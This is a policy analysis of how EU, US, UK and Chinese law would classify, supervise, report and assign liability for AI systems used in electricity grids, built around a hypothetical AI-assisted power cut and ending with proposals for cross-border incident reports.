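Under the amended Act, an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only provides convenience, efficiency or help for users doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

| System | Argument against high-risk status | Argument for it | Likely result |
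|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | It exists to cut costs, and reserves can absorb its errors | A large error could contribute to a power cut | Probably not high-risk |
| Switching assistant | A person makes the decision | It exists partly to prevent dangerous overloads | Probably high-risk |
| Automatic battery controller | A conventional controller limits its actions | It acts alone to keep the grid stable | Almost certainly high-risk |

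The forecast is the hardest to classify. If it is too low, the grid can run short of power, and a power cut can endanger hospital patients. But the amendments were meant to narrow the category of safety components, and counting every program that might contribute to a blackout would also include the weather company's model. The classification would probably change if another program used the forecast to disconnect districts automatically.

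The switching assistant's advice about overloaded lines plainly concerns safety, although the vendor could describe it as only helping users. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task. This exemption might cover summarising the shift log, but it would not cover choosing a switch.

A vendor might argue that a controller that balances the grid all day is not a safety component. The Act's original preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, and the controller is arguably necessary. The 2026 wording about dangerous failures makes this argument hard to sustain. All three results are still predictions, since the requirements do not apply yet.

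The company that puts a system on the market, called the provider in the Act, decides what the system is for. If the vendor sells the assistant only for drafting maintenance schedules and the grid operator starts using it to choose switches, the grid operator becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's legal duties. The vendor would normally have to supply technical documents, disclose known failures and allow testing. But under the 2026 amendments, it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The grid operator would then have to demonstrate the safety of a product it has no right to examine, so it should read the vendor's terms before using the assistant for a new purpose.

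### Who has to answer for the power cut

In the original example, the vendor sells the assistant for switching and is therefore its provider.

| Task | Who has to do it | What it involves | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Vendor | Check the assistant against the AI Act's requirements | From December 2027 |
| Assess | Grid operator | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers | Now |
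| Keep records | Vendor | Keep technical documents for ten years, and the logs it controls for at least six months | From December 2027 |
| Keep records | Grid operator | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | From December 2027 |
| Report | Grid operator | Tell national authorities about significant incidents | Now |
| Report | Vendor | Tell the national AI authority about serious incidents | From December 2027 |
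| Order a correction | National AI authority | Make the vendor correct or withdraw the assistant | From December 2027 for high-risk duties |
| Order a correction | European Commission's AI Office | Make the developer meet the rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2026 |

For AI in critical infrastructure, the vendor assesses its own product, and the Act doesn't require an outside body to check the result. A declaration that the assistant complies is therefore not an independent test, and the grid operator still needs its own safety case. Commitments that AI developers make about their models do not fulfil any of the operator's duties.

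In the European Union, national authorities supervise critical infrastructure systems even when one company builds both the model and the finished product. The AI Office alone supervises many other products built this way. If the American developer sold the switching assistant directly, a national authority would still supervise the assistant, and the AI Office would supervise the model inside it.

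The national authority can question the grid operator and the vendor, and it has two ways to reach the American developer. From December 2027, the vendor and the developer must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. If the authority still can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access.

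No EU authority can compel the British hosting company to answer. The company neither sells the assistant nor uses it, so the AI Act gives it no duties in this case. Even the AI Office's inspectors may enter only premises inside the EU, and only in cases that the office supervises. A British regulator might be able to demand information under British law, but an EU authority can only ask the regulator to do so. The developer chose the hosting company, so the grid operator has no contract with it either.

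Missing records may be a more common problem. Suppose the developer deletes customers' requests after 30 days, and the national authority asks for them after 45. The authority can fine a company for breaking a duty to keep records, but it can't learn what the model received. The grid operator can avoid most of this difficulty by saving every request and answer and recording the model's version number, which it should require the vendor to provide.

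An order to withdraw the assistant would also take it away from the grid operator, possibly at short notice. The operator would then need the same fallback as when a supplier cuts off the service.

### Which reports are due

Besides the AI Act, the EU has the NIS2 Directive on network security, which works through national laws and requires electricity companies and other important services to manage the risks in their computer systems and supply chains. A companion directive on the resilience of critical entities deals with other threats, such as floods and sabotage. Governments identify the companies it covers, and those companies assess their risks and plan how to keep operating.

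Cross-border electricity flows also have their own cybersecurity code, in force since June 2024. It singles out companies whose failure could disrupt electricity supply across borders, requires regular risk assessments and sets security controls, including some on suppliers. A grid operator that buys an AI assistant through a vendor should therefore assess the developer and the hosting company as well as the vendor.

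The table compares reporting rules in the EU and elsewhere. The last column shows whether the hypothetical power cut would be reportable in the EU, and whether the same event would be reportable if it happened in the other countries.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Does the power cut count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 | Significant incident, with or without an attack | 24 hours | Probably |
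| EU, electricity code | Serious cyberattack | 4 hours | No |
| EU, AI Act from December 2027 | Serious incident involving high-risk AI | 15 days, or 2 for the worst disruption | Probably not |
| US, grid security standards | Cyberattack on important grid systems | 1 hour | No |
| US, Department of Energy | More than 50,000 customers without power for an hour | 6 hours | Yes |
| UK, network security regulations | Significant effect on an essential service | 72 hours | Probably |
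| China, incident rules | Serious cybersecurity incident at critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Depends on its official grade |

Surprisingly, the AI Act would probably not require a report, although it is the only law in the table written for AI. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A three-hour power cut is reversible, but if a patient died because of it, the vendor would have to report within ten days.

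EU law therefore probably requires only the grid operator to report, under NIS2. The operator must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The final report must cover the likely cause and any effects in other countries, but the directive doesn't require it to include the version of an AI model. An operator in Spain that uses the same assistant could therefore learn of a power cut in another country without learning that the same software was in use there.

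### Who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If the power cut had injured someone, that person could claim compensation from the vendor for a defective assistant, and perhaps from the American developer as the maker of a defective component. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, so a lawsuit may sometimes uncover information that a regulator could not get.

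The directive doesn't cover damage to property that people use only for business, so a restaurant could not use it to claim for spoiled food. It also doesn't cover the grid operator's commercial losses. How much of those the operator can recover from the vendor depends on their contract. If the power cut costs the operator €2 million and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €200,000, the operator bears the other €1.8 million. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

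### Aviation, rail and machinery

The AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air or rail traffic, so the same language model would be subject to different rules in an aircraft or a train. AI in aircraft and trains can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but most of the Act does not apply to it directly. Its requirements have to be added through the laws for each sector.

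In 2026, the European Union amended seven more articles of its main aviation safety law, so that officials writing detailed rules must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". This wording leaves them more freedom than a direct duty would. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is working on such rules. The law on railway equipment takes the same approach. Governments may also let companies test high-risk AI in real trains and aircraft, under a plan agreed between the company and the authority.

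The 2026 amendments also moved machinery into this group. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. An AI controller built into a machine could therefore fall under different rules from one that manages an electricity network, and a company that sells both has to check each product separately.

### The US, the UK and China

The US regulates critical infrastructure sector by sector, and its guidance on AI is mostly voluntary. Grid companies must follow NERC's security standards, which cover suppliers, software changes and recovery, whether the software is a trained model or a conventional program. The rules for water are much less extensive. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement for states to check water utilities' cybersecurity after three states and two industry groups challenged it in court. OpenMined describes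 critical infrastructure as a key focus of the government's March 2026 cyber strategy, but a strategy does not by itself impose duties on utilities.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its network security regulations of 2018 cover electricity companies and large cloud providers. A government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed requiring companies to first report an incident within 24 hours and giving data centres security duties. It would also cover companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of customers' equipment. This would matter for suppliers of car chargers and home batteries, who can disturb a grid without owning a power station. The data centre rules could give a British regulator more power over the hosting company in the invented case, but they would not give the EU that power.

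China requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store important data inside the country and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. A Chinese grid operator would therefore struggle to send live grid data to an American model hosted in Britain. Operators also need a security review before buying products that could affect national security, and since November 2025 they have had to report serious incidents within an hour.

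This approach avoids much of the problem of unreachable suppliers, because Chinese authorities can question nearly everyone involved. However, it leaves the operator with fewer suppliers to choose from. If many companies then depend on the same few domestic models, the risk of common-mode failure may rise even as the legal position becomes simpler.

### New York's audit of utilities

New York's regulators are trying to find out what AI the state's utilities already use. They see the increasing use of AI to manage utilities as a new risk to critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports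 were due in mid-November.

According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must submit their policies and procedures for AI and a list of how they use it. Regulators will compare these procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. They are concerned about invented output, bias, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and acknowledge that the extent of AI use is unclear.

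One broad definition of AI covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. An ordinary scheduling program arguably fits, even though it contains no trained model. Utilities that read the definition differently could file inventories that are hard to compare. One might list 20 systems and another 200, even though they use the same software.

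The audit is a good first step because a regulator can't oversee systems it doesn't know about. But an inventory can easily miss a feature that a vendor has switched on or a chatbot that staff use without approval. Each entry would also be more useful if it named the supplier, the country where the system runs and the physical action it can affect. Without those details, the hypothetical switching assistant might appear as one line, with no mention of the American model or the British servers.

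### Three proposals

Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to build in safeguards before AI becomes too expensive to change. Their December 2026 agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, draws on how people managed the risks of earlier technologies. They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks since. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report from a workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, similarly compares AI to remote connections, which helped operators monitor their equipment but also gave attackers a new way in.

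The case for acting early is strongest when a choice is hard to reverse, as with the power equipment in a data centre. Software is usually easier to change, but the staff who could do the work without it may be gone. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene. They also think the current investment boom can cover the cost of safeguards. That may be true for large AI companies, but it does not help a small waterworks unless some of the money reaches the waterworks.

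Another proposal is to designate AI itself as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the US president to add AI to the official list of critical sectors. The new sector would include model developers, data centres, chip makers and the services that deliver models to customers. The paper uses four tests that CISA has proposed for a new sector:

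- Its parts provide a common function.
- Its disruption would cause debilitating harm.
- Existing rules do not manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

Designation would give the sector a lead government agency and formal ways to share threat information. ARI argues this is necessary because other sectors depend on models from only a few companies. The second test is the most doubtful today. The November 2025 Cloudflare outage disrupted two major AI developers, with no reported interruption of power or water. That could change if more operators let AI act alone.

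Designation alone would also provide less protection than its name suggests. Water is already a designated sector, yet attackers disrupted water utilities in several states in 2026. ARI also wants Congress to let the government set minimum security standards, which would probably matter more than designation because companies could not ignore them.

Neither proposal would give a country power over infrastructure abroad. In *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, Kallenborn and Willis (2025) propose a category for facilities and systems whose disruption could harm societies around the world. They point out that countries may depend on such a facility without legal authority over how its owner manages risk. Foreign, trade and defence ministries may therefore need to work alongside the domestic agencies that usually handle infrastructure.

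The British data centre in the example would not qualify if it served only one grid operator. If it instead ran the switching assistants of operators in 15 countries, one fault could affect all 15, but only the British government could readily send inspectors. The other countries could help pay for a backup site or agree on joint monitoring; Kallenborn and Willis suggest similar options. The host country would gain influence over its neighbours but might face pressure to let them interfere. Their article is a first attempt to define the category and does not settle which facilities belong in it.

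### Cost, delay, duplication and sovereignty

New duties are hardest on small operators. CSET's findings include differences in resources. Suppose assessing an AI system properly costs €300,000. A grid company with five million customers would pay 6 cents per customer, while a waterworks with 10,000 customers would pay €30. If a vendor did the assessment once for 50 waterworks of that size, the cost would fall to 60 cents per customer, but each waterworks would still have to check its own sensors, staff and fallback. A small operator could instead keep the AI in an advisory role, which requires less evidence.

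Delaying an AI system can also reduce safety, if the AI is better than the system it replaces. Suppose a new controller would cut the number of dangerous outages from 0.2 a year to 0.1. A year-long review would then lead to an average of 0.1 more outages. If one such controller in 20 has a hidden fault that would cause four outages before anyone removed it, a review that always finds the fault would prevent an average of 0.2. On these figures, the review improves safety only if it catches more than half of the faults. Regulators should therefore ask for tests that are likely to find faults, and let low-risk uses go ahead in the meantime.

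The complaint about duplication is well founded. After a cyberattack, an EU grid operator might have to file one report under the electricity code and others under NIS2, while its vendor reports under product laws. The EU has removed some overlap. A high-risk product that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's law on digital products can also count as meeting those of the AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several laws. A single form would save staff time during an emergency if it covered everything each authority needed.

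Sovereignty is harder to deal with. Few governments would let foreign officials inspect a data centre that also holds their own citizens' information, and the US may object to EU orders against American companies. Pendleton and colleagues also describe reflexive opposition to regulation within the US. But foreign inspectors are not always necessary. The British regulator could inspect the site and share its findings, or the grid operator could insist on a contract that lets an independent auditor visit. If the supplier refuses both, the operator can still limit what the AI can do. This is often quicker than waiting for a treaty, although it gives up some of the benefit.

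### What a cross-border incident report should contain

Sharing a report requires much less trust than letting in an inspector. The report is useful abroad only if other operators can learn from it whether they have the same weakness and what to do about it.

| Entry | Example from the invented power cut | Why another operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and effect | 18:42 UTC; 60,000 customers lost power for three hours | To compare it with events on its own network |
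| Product and version | Assistant 1.4; the developer updated its model seven days earlier | To check whether it has the same software |
| What the AI did | Recommended opening a line; a person approved it | To judge how much authority the AI had |
| Input and output | Correct line readings, but a wrong switching order | To try to reproduce the error |
| Missed safeguards | The automatic check covered overloads but not voltage | To look for the same gap |
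| Response | Staff disabled the assistant after 40 minutes and used manual procedures | To prepare its own response |
| Other users | The vendor has sold the same version in eight countries | To see who else needs a warning |
| What is still unknown | Whether the model update caused the error | To avoid acting on a guess |

The report should state whether the AI caused the failure, contributed to it or was only present, as it was in the CrowdStrike outage. When accounts conflict, as those of Amazon and the newspaper's sources did about an AI coding tool, the report should give both and the evidence for each.

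Other operators need the product name and the safe response long before the investigation ends. Suppose the vendor installs a faulty update at one new customer each day, and the first customer loses power on the day of installation. If a warning reached the others within 24 hours, only one more customer would have installed the update, compared with 15 more if the warning came after 15 days, the AI Act's general limit.

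The official report on Europe's June 2024 market decoupling is a useful model for the fuller version. It traces events minute by minute across several countries, names the areas that left the common market, and states that some of the warnings were wrong. The NATS error log is an example to avoid because it did not identify the flight plan responsible.

Companies may leave embarrassing details out of reports if they expect a lawsuit. NIS2 partly addresses this by providing that reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, although the company can still be liable for the failure. A report can also help attackers if it describes a weakness that other operators have not yet fixed. The vendor should therefore send the technical details privately to every customer with the affected version, and publish them once those customers have installed a fix or switched the assistant off.
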